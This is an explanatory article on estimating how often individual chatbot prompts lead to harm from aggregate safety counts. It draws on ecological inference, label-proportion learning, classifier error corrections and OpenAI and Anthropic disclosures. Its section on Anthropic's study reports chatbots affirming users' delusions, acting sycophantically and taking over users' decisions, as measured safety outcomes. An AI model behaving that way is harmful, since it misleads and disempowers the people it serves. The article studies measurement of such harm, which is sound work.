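# Inferring Per-Prompt Harm Rates from Aggregate Incident Counts

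## Batch counts and per-prompt rates

Companies that run AI chatbots track how often their systems take part in harmful conversations, and some publish the results as totals or percentages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), for instance, reported that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages showed signs of suicidal thinking. Companies keep the labels on individual conversations private because releasing them would expose the users. Inferring per-prompt harm rates from aggregate incident counts means trying to work out from the totals which prompts, kinds of prompt or small number of users produced them. Engineers repairing a model and businesses deciding whether to offer it to their customers care more about which requests go wrong than about how many do. How much they can infer depends mostly on what data they have besides the totals.

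### Terms

A prompt is what a user sends to the model, together with any earlier turns included in the model's input. A conversation is the whole exchange and may contain many prompts. A harm label is a judgment of whether one conversation or message is harmful under a stated definition, written 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Labels can come from human reviewers or from a classifier, which is a program that sorts text into categories.

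The per-prompt harm rate, η(x), is the probability that prompt x leads to a harmful outcome. The notation comes from machine learning. *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (Applebaum, Dick et al., 2026) uses η(x) = P(y = 1 | x) for the probability that a case with visible features x has the label y = 1.

The values η(x) can take depend on what the label describes. If the label describes only the user's words, such as signs of distress in a message, a consistent labeller gives the same words the same label every time, so η(x) is either 0 or 1. If the label describes the model's reply, η(x) can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because chatbots normally choose their words partly at random and can give both safe and dangerous answers to the same prompt.

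A batch is a group of conversations for which an analyst knows only the number of harmful ones: a week's traffic, say, or a country's. The technical literature calls it a "bag". The harm count is the number of harmful conversations, messages or users that someone reports for the batch. If the conversations in a batch begin with prompts x₁ to x_N, and each gets one reply, the expected harm count is simply η(x₁) + … + η(x_N). The base rate is the harm rate over all traffic, an average of the per-prompt rates in which each prompt weighs as much as its share p(x) of the traffic:

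base rate = Σ p(x) η(x)

Developers publish something like the left-hand side. The interest lies in the terms on the right.

### Ten harmful conversations in 10,000

Suppose a developer reports 10 harmful conversations in a batch of 10,000. Each conversation has one prompt and one reply, and no two prompts are alike. The harm rate in the batch is 0.1%.

Ten harmful conversations in a batch of 10,000 prompts could arise from very different per-prompt rates. Every prompt could carry the same small risk, η(x) = 0.001, or ten prompts could fail every time while the other 9,990 never do. A hundred prompts that each fail one time in ten would also fit. Even if we knew that exactly ten prompts were responsible, there would be about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose them.

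These possibilities call for different fixes. If ten prompts always fail, a developer who finds them can remove the problem by changing how the model handles those ten. If every prompt carries the same risk, there are no particular prompts to fix, and only a general improvement in the model will lower the count.

More counts cannot show how harm is distributed across prompts, as long as the batches are random samples of traffic and the analyst cannot see inside them. If one prompt in a thousand always fails and the rest never do, a randomly drawn conversation has a 0.1% chance of being harmful. The chance is the same in the uniform world, where every prompt has a 0.1% chance of failing. In both worlds the counts for batches of 10,000 follow the same binomial distribution, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of about 3.2. Someone with a million such counts could estimate the base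 rate very precisely but could not tell which world produced them. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value. Here the base rate is identified, but the individual η(x) are not.

Sending the same 10,000 prompts to the same model again would show whether ten prompts always fail or every prompt carries the same risk. If ten prompts always fail, the same ten will fail again. If the risk is uniform, about ten conversations will again turn out harmful, but there is about a 99% chance that none of them comes from the original ten prompts. An analyst who can't rerun prompts can still make progress by looking at what the batches contain and comparing batches whose contents differ.

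### Three questions about harm

People trying to explain a harm count may want to know whether a given conversation was harmful, how often a given prompt leads to harm, or which users account for the harm. These questions are easy to confuse, and an answer to one can be nearly useless for answering the others.

Whether a conversation was harmful depends on what happened that one time, so knowing η(x) exactly is not enough to determine it. If a prompt fails three times in ten, someone still has to read the reply to find out whether it was one of the failures. A harmful conversation also does not prove that its prompt is dangerous. In the uniform world, all ten bad conversations began with prompts that go well 999 times in 1,000.

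A prompt's harm rate depends on both the prompt and the model. It changes when the developer changes the model, even if users send the same prompts, so a rate inferred from old counts may describe a model that nobody uses any more.

To learn which users account for the harm, an analyst needs to know which user sent each prompt. Ten harmful conversations may come from ten people or from one. Volume matters as much as risk. A user who sends 5,000 prompts at a harm rate of 0.1% can expect five harmful conversations, as many as a user who sends ten prompts at a rate of 50%. Published figures seldom help. In addition to its figure for messages, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure for messages also includes implicit signs, and the two shares have different denominators, so dividing one by the other doesn't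 give the number of such messages that a typical user in this group sent.

### Four positions an analyst can be in

Public readers can see the published figures but not the prompts, and sometimes they can't even calculate a rate. In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) reports that the company gave the number of cases it had passed to the police that quarter but no baseline for comparison. It helps when a developer also publishes the share of its traffic that falls to each prompt type, such as health questions or requests for code. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 28.1% of requests were for practical advice, 21% for writing and 4.6% for coding help. Even with these shares and an overall harm rate, a reader doesn't know what share of the harmful conversations began as requests for practical advice.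 More counts should follow in 2027, when OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report, according to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT teen safety*.

A business customer, by contrast, can have every prompt and lack only the labels. For example, a tutoring company might build its service on a developer's model and log every prompt and reply. Once a month, the developer tells the company how many of its conversations broke the rules, but not which ones. The company could label the logs itself, but it might interpret the rules differently from the developer and so produce different labels. The closest documented parallel is in advertising. As Applebaum and colleagues describe it, a website that shows advertisements records each click, but any sales happen on the advertiser's site. To protect users from tracking, some browsers give the first website only the number of sales its clicks led to.

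The developer's own analyst, or a research partner admitted on the same terms, works for an organisation that holds both the prompts and the labels, but privacy rules restrict what the analyst can see. The rules may allow access to categories of prompt but not their text, and may withhold any category below a minimum number of users or conversations. They may also require differential privacy, a guarantee that one person's data barely changes the results, which engineers provide by adding random noise to the counts. This analyst may still be able to choose how to form the batches, a considerable advantage over having to use whatever totals are published. *CriteoPrivateAds* (2025), a paper on a dataset for designing private advertising systems, describes a service in Google's Chrome browser that let an analyst specify a set of cases and get back a noisy estimate of the share with a positive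 label. An analyst with similar access to chatbot traffic could compare all medication questions with those from new accounts, though each further split makes the groups smaller and the noise relatively larger.

An auditor who can send prompts to the model can estimate η(x) without any totals, by sending the same prompt a thousand times and counting the harmful replies. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that it failed in five key areas. But auditors don't know p(x), how often real users send each prompt, so a prompt that fails every time may be one that nobody outside the test has ever typed. OpenAI similarly warns that error rates on its own tests, which it fills with deliberately difficult conversations, do not represent average traffic.

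### Where the methods come from

Political scientists faced this problem long before chatbots, because ballots are secret. They know how many people in a district voted for a candidate and, from the census, how many belong to each social group, but not how each group voted. They use the term "ecological inference" for estimating the behaviour of individuals or subgroups from such totals. "Ecological" means that the data describe an environment, such as a district, rather than the individual people in it. King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, traces the problem to a 1919 study by William Ogburn and Inez Goltra, who wanted to know how newly enfranchised women in Oregon had voted.

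King reconstructs their difficulty with two precincts of equal size. In one, 40% of the voters are women and 40% of all voters oppose a measure. In the other, both figures are 60%. These totals can't establish whether women oppose the measure more than men do, even though opposition is higher where there are more women. They are consistent with every woman opposing it and every man supporting it, but also with 80% of the men and only 20% of the women across the two precincts opposing it.

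The warning became famous in 1950, when the sociologist William Robinson compared literacy and immigration in the 1930 US census. States with more immigrants had lower illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.53 (later researchers corrected it to −0.46). Among individuals, however, being an immigrant was positively correlated with illiteracy, at +0.12. The state correlation was negative because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native population was more literate. Inferring individual patterns from group patterns is now called the "ecological fallacy".

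Two rival methods appeared in 1953 and dominated the field for nearly half a century, according to King's *Geography, Statistics, and Ecological Inference*. Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis calculated the range of answers consistent with the totals. Leo Goodman fitted a regression line across districts, which gives a single answer but needs stronger assumptions. King shows how badly those assumptions can fail. In one Ohio district in 1990, 55,054 of the 80,760 people of voting age were black and 19,896 people voted for the Democratic candidate, so the number of black Democratic voters could have been anywhere from 0 to 19,896. An expert witness in a federal court case, using a version of Goodman's regression, estimated black support for that candidate at 109.63%. Members of the public who read a safety report see the same kind of table, with prompt types in place of racial groups and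 harm labels in place of votes.

Machine learning researchers took up a related problem in the 2000s, called learning from label proportions (LLP). The analyst can see every case in a batch but not the individual labels, which is the business customer's situation. LLP has the more ambitious aim of building a predictor that works on single cases. Kück and de Freitas (2012, dating from 2005), in *Learning about individuals from group statistics*, again used voting as an example. If 73% of one district and 25% of another voted for a party, and census records describe the people in each, a program can search for a rule that links personal characteristics to votes and reproduces both percentages. *∝SVM for learning with label proportions* (2013) pointed out that, if such methods work, sensitive facts about individuals might leak from proportions alone. The same concern applies to harm counts,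 since a developer publishes only totals to keep the individual labels private.

Interest in LLP revived when web browsers began to restrict the tracking of users across sites, which left advertisers with totals instead of individual records. Applebaum and colleagues credit Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox with much of this change. Google built its own aggregation tools for Chrome, but Chavez (2025) announced in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* that the company would retire them, partly because few had adopted them. A common standard is still being developed. *Attribution Level 1* (2026), a working draft from the web standards body W3C, would give sites only combined and noised counts of sales and similar outcomes.

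Advertising has also shaped what the methods assume. Much of the recent theory deals with random batches, which are formed without regard to what the cases contain. In *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that real batches are rarely random, and they found in experiments that methods built for random batches do less well on other kinds. Harm counts by week, country or product come from structured batches, whose contents differ systematically.

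## What AI developers publish and how the counts are made

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published estimates of how often troubling conversations occur on their chatbots. They count different things and disclose different amounts about the traffic behind their numbers. Both rely mostly on software to label conversations, and when harm is rare, the software's false positives can outnumber the real cases.

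### OpenAI's shares of users and messages

The October 2025 release that put suicidal thinking at 0.05% of messages covers three kinds of conversation. For each, OpenAI estimated what share of messages, and what share of users active in a given week, showed signs of the problem.

| Signs of | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thinking, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
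| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Emotional reliance here means an attachment to ChatGPT that may come at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations.

These figures cover one batch of users and one batch of messages, with three labels on each. OpenAI gave no dates for the traffic, no total number of users or messages, and no breakdown by country or topic. The newspaper Dawn, in *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025), used a total of 800 million weekly users to convert the 0.15% into about 1.2 million people. The same calculation can't be done for messages without knowing how many there were.

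The three shares can't be added together either, because one person can show signs of more than one problem. The share of users in at least one group is between 0.15%, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and 0.37%, if they don't overlap at all.

OpenAI's labels describe what users wrote. A person in crisis who gets a good answer counts the same as one who gets a dangerous answer. For ChatGPT's replies, OpenAI published only relative changes. It estimated that a model update had cut the rate of replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in both difficult mental health conversations and conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% in conversations showing emotional reliance. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, so readers can't tell what the harm rate was before or after the update.

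The absolute failure rates in the release come from OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests, and they can't be scaled down by a fixed fraction to fit ordinary traffic, because failures fell by different percentages in the two settings. On the mental health test, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%. The estimated reduction in real traffic was 65%. For emotional reliance, failures fell by 94% on the test and about 80% in traffic. For suicide and self-harm, the reduction was slightly smaller on the test than in traffic.

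Information about what people use ChatGPT for has to come from other sources. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, summarises a separate OpenAI study of 1.58 million messages. In that study, requests for guidance made up 28.3% of use, writing 28.1% and information-seeking 21.3%. Later releases may be hard to compare with the October one because OpenAI warns that it is still refining its definitions and methods. A change in the figures between two releases could reflect a new definition instead of a change in harm.

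### Anthropic's rates by topic

Anthropic's most detailed figures come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which counts conversations with "disempowerment potential", the risk that a chatbot will distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments for the user or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. The sample contained 1,499,397 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. A model rated each relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three risks.

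The most common severe problem was distortion of reality, such as when the chatbot tells a user that a delusion is true. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations (about 1,140). This label depends partly on the chatbot's replies, and the rate is an average across several models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled about 62% of the traffic, Claude Haiku 4.5 about 22% and Claude Opus 4.5 about 13%.

The count depends heavily on the severity cut-off. The study reports 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe distortion of reality, roughly 0.5% of the sample and six times the rate for severe cases alone. Lowering the cut-off also changes which problem looks most common. Distortion of reality ranks first among severe cases, but when moderate cases are included, the most common problem is the chatbot taking over people's decisions, with 13,172 conversations.

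Sharma and colleagues also split their week of traffic by topic, which OpenAI did not do. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment. The rate was roughly 5% for society and culture and for healthcare and wellness, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. Anthropic had a label and a topic for each conversation, so it could count these rates directly instead of inferring them from totals. The published figures give a single rate for all conversations on relationships and lifestyle, so they don't show which prompts within that topic have higher rates.

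To measure trends over time, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common over the period. Part of the increase may have come from users bringing more personal problems to the chatbot, since the riskiest topics grew. But the rates also rose within those topics, so the change in topics can't explain all of it. The study could not determine whether the models had changed, different people had started giving feedback, or users had become more willing to talk about their troubles.

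### OpenAI's report on teenagers

OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026. The Reuters account carried by Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), gives usage figures but no harm rates. According to the account, fewer than 2% of teenagers used the chatbot for more than three hours without stopping, and in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or left within five minutes.

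A harm rate for teenagers would also depend on who is counted as a teenager. OpenAI, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, places people in its teen version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. A rate for this group would include adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers and leave out teenagers whom it mistakes for adults.

A count of the safety alerts ChatGPT sends to parents would have a different weakness, because it would cover only the cases the system detected. Common Sense Media, the child-safety group, set up more than a dozen test accounts and found that alerts about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often arrived late or not at all. OpenAI replied, according to Geo News, that much of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active.

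### How Anthropic Insights produces a count

Sharma and colleagues used the tool presented in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which was designed to let Anthropic study its traffic without anyone reading the conversations. The company now calls it Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the current version and explains how its results can mislead.

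A run starts with a random sample of conversations and a fixed list of questions, called facets, such as what task the user is working on or whether the chatbot ever pushes back. Claude reads each conversation and answers the questions, except for simple ones like the number of messages, which ordinary code handles. If the answers are numbers or multiple-choice options, the tool adds them up.

The tool first turns each open-ended answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the answers into clusters by repeatedly assigning each one to the nearest cluster centre and recalculating the centres. The tool discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and Claude writes a title and a short description for each remaining cluster. The analyst receives these descriptions, the tallies and the number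 of conversations in each group, but never the conversations themselves.

The method is cheap enough to use for finding rare events. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of running it on 100,000 conversations at $48.81. The disempowerment study saved money by first using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 to remove conversations that had little to do with the subject. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated only the remaining 110,233 of the 1.5 million conversations, or 7.35%.

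Screening affects the count in two ways. By design, the screener removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, because the researchers did not think a chatbot should empower such users, so the harm count can't include those conversations. The screener also removes some harmful conversations by mistake. When the researchers ran the screener and Opus on 5,000 conversations with user feedback, the screener removed 11.7% of those that Opus rated as moderate or severe for disempowerment. It may miss a different share in ordinary traffic, where it removes about 93% of conversations, compared with 78% in that test.

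Anthropic's advice for interpreting the results first covers the problem of questions that force an answer. In its example, Claude is asked about each user's attitude to running and might decide that someone who asks for book recommendations dislikes it, because reading is a stationary activity. Similarly, if Claude is asked what the chatbot did wrong, it will find a fault in every conversation, however small, and the results will exaggerate how often things go wrong. Anthropic recommends offering a "nothing notable" option or first using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations. The disempowerment study did both, screening the traffic and including a "none" rating.

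Cluster descriptions can also make ordinary behaviour sound worse than it is. The instructions for writing them slightly favour descriptions of harm, and Claude tends to name a problem when asked to look for one. Legal guidance can be described as "uncredentialed legal advice", and agreeing with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same conversations will also produce different clusters. About 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but each goes into only one cluster. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to measure how common something is with fixed categories, and to use clusters to learn what those categories contain.

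Tamkin and colleagues created 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, and the tool recovered the topics with 94% accuracy. This result does little to settle whether the tool's harm labels are right, because each new question put to the tool needs its own check. Anthropic points out that the test did not cover judgments about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, and says that nobody should cite the result in support of such judgments.

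Those checks can be small. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, prepared a set of questions for Anthropic to run on about 250,000 conversations. They tested each question on ten public conversations and found that a model's answers matched their own 56% of the time. After they rewrote the instructions, agreement reached 100%, but they measured it on the same examples they had used to find the mistakes. On some five-point scales the model kept choosing 3, so they switched to six points to remove the middle option.

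Anthropic's researchers can run the tool, and a few outside partners can use it through Anthropic's staff. Everyone else has to rely on what they publish. The published rates may be a poor guide for a company that builds its product on Claude, because the disempowerment study covers only the consumer chatbot. But Sharma and colleagues released their rating instructions, so a company that keeps logs could apply them to its own conversations.

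### Classifier errors when harm is rare

Two numbers describe how well a classifier works. Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it leaves alone. Let p be the true share of harmful conversations in a batch and q the share that the classifier flags. The flags include the harmful conversations it catches and the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

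q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose 0.07% of conversations are harmful and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. Out of a million conversations, 700 are harmful. The classifier catches 630 of them and misses 70. It also flags about 999 of the 999,300 harmless conversations. Altogether it flags 1,629 conversations, of which only about 39% are harmful. The flagged share is 0.163% of the total, more than twice the true rate.

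With the correct sensitivity and specificity, the formula turns 0.163% back into 0.07%. If the developer instead takes the specificity to be 99.95%, an error of only 0.05 percentage points, the corrected estimate is about 0.126%, nearly double the true rate. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. Taking the sensitivity to be 80% instead of 90% gives an estimate of 0.079%. Underestimating specificity can even produce an impossible result. At an assumed specificity of 99.8%, the formula gives a negative harm rate.

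Measuring specificity this precisely takes a lot of labelled data. To be 95% confident that a classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.05% of harmless conversations, a developer would have to check about 6,000 of them and find no false flags.

It's often easier to check the flags themselves. In a footnote to its October 2025 figures, OpenAI discusses precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are unsafe, and recall, which is another name for sensitivity. The number of correct flags equals q × precision and also p × recall, so:

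p = q × precision / recall

Reviewers who read 400 flagged conversations could estimate a precision of 39% to within about five percentage points. Recall is harder to estimate because reviewers have to find the harmful conversations that the classifier missed, which in the example make up about one in 14,000 of the unflagged conversations. Precision also depends on how common harm is. If the harm rate were 0.7% instead of 0.07%, the same classifier would have a precision of 86%, so a precision measured on one batch of conversations may be badly wrong for another.

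OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one in 10,000 people, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI also estimates that one in 10,000 messages shows signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a classifier with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of more than 99.991% for most of its flags to be correct.

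OpenAI didn't publish its precision or recall, or say whether it had corrected its percentages for errors. If 0.07% is the uncorrected share of users flagged and recall is 90%, the true share could be anywhere from zero to about 0.078%, depending on the precision.

Counting users adds another source of error, because each message a user sends can be misclassified. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, its mistakes are independent, and a single flag is enough to count the user, then someone who sends 100 harmless messages in a week has about a 0.1% chance of being counted. That is higher than OpenAI's figure for the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI doesn't explain how it turns labels on messages or conversations into labels on users.

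Anthropic's figure for severe distortion of reality is also vulnerable to small errors. The roughly 1,140 severe cases are about 1% of the conversations that passed the screener. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of those conversations as severe, those errors alone could account for the whole figure. Sharma and colleagues compared Opus's ratings with a person's on 50 conversations, using seven scales. The two agreed exactly in 74% of the 350 comparisons and were within one level of each other in 96%. Even perfect agreement on 50 conversations would be compatible with an error rate of up to 6%. Sampling error is much smaller. With 1,140 cases, it would put the rate between about 0.072% and 0.080%. The researchers caution against treating their results as high-precision estimates.

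In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) tested a safety classifier that the company Reflection built to review chatbot logs. At its default setting, it wrongly flagged 11.6% of safe requests and 5.8% of safe replies. With a stricter threshold that limited false flags to 5%, it caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful replies, more than any of the seven other models in the comparison. If it performed the same way on traffic in which 0.07% of requests were harmful, only about one in 90 flagged requests would be harmful.

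Real traffic may be easier to classify than this test, which includes many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Ovalle and colleagues advise developers to set the threshold on a sample of their own conversations. But the test is too small to establish the specificity that rare harms require. Of its 1,716 safe requests, a classifier with 99.9% specificity would wrongly flag about two and one with 99.95% specificity about one, so it would be hard to tell them apart from the results.

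All these calculations also assume that each conversation has a correct label. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge replies in serious mental health conversations, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Experts would presumably agree more about ordinary conversations. But in difficult cases, a classifier's measured accuracy depends on whose judgment the developer treats as correct.

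A developer is in the best position to make the Rogan–Gladen correction because it can label samples of its own traffic. A business customer with complete logs could estimate the error rates by reviewing some of its conversations, provided the developer disclosed which ones the classifier had flagged. An auditor could write conversations with known content and ask the developer to run the classifier on them, although measuring specificity would take thousands of realistic, harmless conversations. The public can only try plausible error rates and see how much the estimate changes.

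Comparing prompt types requires separate error rates for each type. At the same strict threshold, Iris Content Guard caught 88.3% of harmful requests involving grooming and coercive control but only 61.1% of those involving chemical weapons. If both kinds of request were equally common, the classifier would catch 44% more of the first kind. False flags can also make equally harmful topics look different. If two topics had a true harm rate of 0.07%, and a classifier had 90% sensitivity on both but a specificity of 99.9% on one and 99.95% on the other, it would flag 0.163% of conversations on the first topic and 0.113% on the second. In Anthropic's study, screening may also have widened the gap between topics, because a software conversation that the screener discards can no longer be rated severe by mistake, while a relationship conversation that passes still can.

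## What totals reveal about the harm rates of prompt types

People who can't see any prompts may still know each batch's composition, the share of its conversations that belongs to each prompt type. We assume for now that the harm counts contain no classifier errors. If each type's harm rate stays the same across batches, and the compositions differ enough, the counts determine those rates, but not the rates of individual prompts within a type.

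### One equation per batch

Let r₁ be the harm rate of the first prompt type, r₂ that of the second, and so on up to r_K. Each is an average of η(x) over the prompts of that type, weighted by how often users send them. If a batch contains N₁ conversations of the first type, N₂ of the second and so on, then:

expected harm count = N₁r₁ + N₂r₂ + … + N_K r_K

The analyst knows how many conversations of each type there are and wants the rates. Dividing both sides by the batch size shows that a batch's overall rate is the sum of each type's share times its rate. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026) call this the accounting identity in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*.

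Each batch gives one equation, so finding K rates takes at least K batches, and K of them must have linearly independent mixes of prompt types. Two batches with the same mix give the same equation, apart from chance variation in the counts.

Batches with different mixes of prompts may still not be enough to determine each type's harm rate. Suppose health questions make up 30% of traffic every week, while personal advice rises from 10% to 20% to 30% and everything else falls from 60% to 50% to 40%. The three weeks give three equations for the three harm rates, but the third equation is twice the second minus the first. We can calculate from the counts how much riskier advice is than everything else, but not how risky health questions are. The requirement is known as a rank condition. In a table of shares with a row for each batch and a column for each type, no column may be a weighted sum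 of the others. Here, the health column is three-sevenths of the sum of the other two.

The rates also have to stay constant. If they can change every week, each new week adds K unknown rates but only one equation, so collecting more weeks never helps. Cho and Manski (2008), in *Cross‐Level/Ecological Inference*, describe the same problem in elections, where each extra precinct adds two unknowns but only one equation. A type's harm rate can change even if the model doesn't. If people who used to ask for advice about job interviews start asking about abusive partners, the rate for personal advice may rise even though η(x) hasn't changed for any prompt.

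### Two weeks of traffic

Suppose a developer publishes these figures for two weeks of 1,000,000 conversations each:

| | Week one | Week two |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Everything else | 900,000 | 800,000 |
| Harm count | 190 | 280 |

Week one alone gives a range for each rate. If all 190 harmful conversations were about personal advice, the rate for advice was 19 per 10,000. If none were, it was zero. By the same reasoning, the rate for everything else was between 0 and 2.1 per 10,000. These are the limits that Duncan and Davis calculated. For a type with N conversations, in a batch with H harmful conversations and M conversations of other types, they are:

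lowest possible rate = max(0, H − M) / N

highest possible rate = min(H, N) / N

Their example, which Cho and Manski reproduce, covers 409,853 employed women in Chicago in 1940. Of these, 33,674 worked in domestic service and 27,601 were not white. These totals are consistent with any share of the nonwhite women being domestic workers. But domestic workers outnumbered nonwhite women by 6,073, so at least that many domestic workers were white. Between 1.6% and 8.8% of white women therefore worked in domestic service.

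With harm counts, the lower limit is nearly always zero because harm is so rare. In week one, it would rise above zero only for a type that made up more than 99.98% of the traffic. The upper limit is the base rate divided by the type's share, so it is higher for rarer types, whether or not they are dangerous. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages showed signs of suicidal thinking, and a later report put practical advice at 28.1% of requests and coding help at 4.6%. If all these figures described the same traffic, the rate could be at most 0.18% for practical advice and 1.1% for coding help, and coding's limit would be higher only because coding requests are rarer.

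An analyst who assumes that the rates were the same in both weeks can do better. Write a for the rate for advice and b for the rate for everything else:

100,000a + 900,000b = 190

200,000a + 800,000b = 280

Doubling the week-one equation and subtracting the week-two equation leaves 1,000,000b = 100, so b is 1 per 10,000. Everything else therefore accounts for 90 of the harmful conversations in week one. The remaining 100 were about advice, so a is 10 per 10,000.

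These answers are less precise than the counts. Counts of rare events vary by roughly their square root, which is about 14 for week one and 17 for week two. Solving the equations magnifies that variation, because the advice rate a is nine times the week-two count minus eight times the week-one count, all divided by a million. The standard error is about 1.9 per 10,000 for advice and 0.3 per 10,000 for everything else. If someone had labelled the advice conversations directly and found 300 harmful ones among 300,000, the standard error for advice would be 0.6 per 10,000.

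The estimates become less precise as the traffic compositions become more alike. If advice had risen only from 10% to 11% of traffic, the standard error for its harm rate would have been about 18 per 10,000, nearly twice the rate.

Suppose the developer updated the model between the two weeks. The update raised the rate for everything else from 1 to 1.5 per 10,000 and left advice at 10, so week two had 320 harmful conversations instead of 280. An analyst who doesn't know about the update will solve the same equations and get 13.6 for advice and 0.6 for everything else. The estimate for advice is more than a third too high. The estimate for everything else is below the true rate in either week, and an analyst who compared it with an earlier estimate of 1 would conclude that the rate had fallen, when it had risen by 50%. More traffic would reduce chance variation but wouldn't correct this error.

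The estimates of 13.6 and 0.6 both look plausible. The problem would show only if the update raised the true rate above 2.25 per 10,000, which would make the estimate for everything else negative.

A third week would allow a check, since two rates would then have to fit three counts. Cho and Manski note that if no set of constant rates satisfies all the equations, the assumption that rates are constant must be wrong. But real counts never fit exactly, and the check may be too weak to help. Suppose advice reaches 30% of traffic in week three and the updated model is still in use. The expected harm count is 405, while a straight line through weeks one and two predicts 450. Chance alone would produce gaps with a standard deviation of about 43, so a gap of 45 would probably not look unusual to the analyst. Someone who knew the date of the update could drop week one and solve the equations for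 the other two weeks, which would give the correct rates of 10 and 1.5 on average.

### How batch boundaries change the answer

*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) shows how much a result can depend on where the boundaries between groups fall. It used census data to compare race and illiteracy among Americans aged ten and over. About 16% of black Americans and 2.7% of white Americans were illiterate, and the correlation between race and illiteracy among individuals was 0.203. The correlation between the percentage of black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents was 0.773 across the 48 states and 0.946 across the Census Bureau's nine divisions.

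The correlation among individuals depends on how many people in each area were both black and illiterate. The correlation between areas depends only on each group's total, and many different overlaps could produce the same totals. Robinson derived a formula linking the two correlations and used it to explain why merging areas usually strengthens the correlation between areas. Larger areas contain more varied people, so averaging hides more of the differences between individuals. For immigrants, the misleading negative correlation was −0.526 across states and −0.619 across divisions.

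Batch boundaries can do the same to harm rates. Suppose a chatbot operates in two countries with 1,000,000 conversations a week in each. In country A, the harm rate is 20 per 10,000 for advice and 2 for everything else. In country B, where the chatbot is safer, the rates are 5 and 0.5. Advice becomes more common in both countries:

| | Advice, week one | Advice, week two | Harm count, week one | Harm count, week two |
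|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 10% | 20% | 380 | 560 |
| Country B | 30% | 40% | 185 | 230 |

Over all four million conversations, the true harm rates are 9.5 per 10,000 for advice and 1.35 per 10,000 for everything else. If the developer publishes weekly totals, readers see 565 harmful conversations in the week when advice is 20% of traffic and 790 in the week when it is 30%. Solving for the two rates from these totals gives 11.8 and 0.6 per 10,000. These estimates exaggerate the difference, but they still correctly show that advice is the riskier type.

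Totals by country lead to the opposite conclusion. Country A has 940 harmful conversations and 15% advice, while Country B has 415 and 35%. Solving for the two rates gives −6.5 per 10,000 for advice and 6.7 for everything else. A negative rate is impossible, and a reader who rounded it up to zero would conclude that advice was harmless. Country B has more advice but less harm because its chatbot happens to be safer. If the developer published all four counts, readers could solve for each country separately and get the right rates for both.

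### Goodman's regression and King's model

When there are more batches than types, an analyst can fit a line through the batches, as Goodman's regression does for elections. In the two-week example, the overall harm rate was 1.9 per 10,000 when advice made up 10% of traffic and 2.8 when it made up 20%. Extending the line to 0% gives the rate for everything else, 1 per 10,000, and extending it to 100% gives the rate for advice, 10 per 10,000. The estimate for advice has such a large error because no week came near 100% advice, so the line has to be extended a long way.

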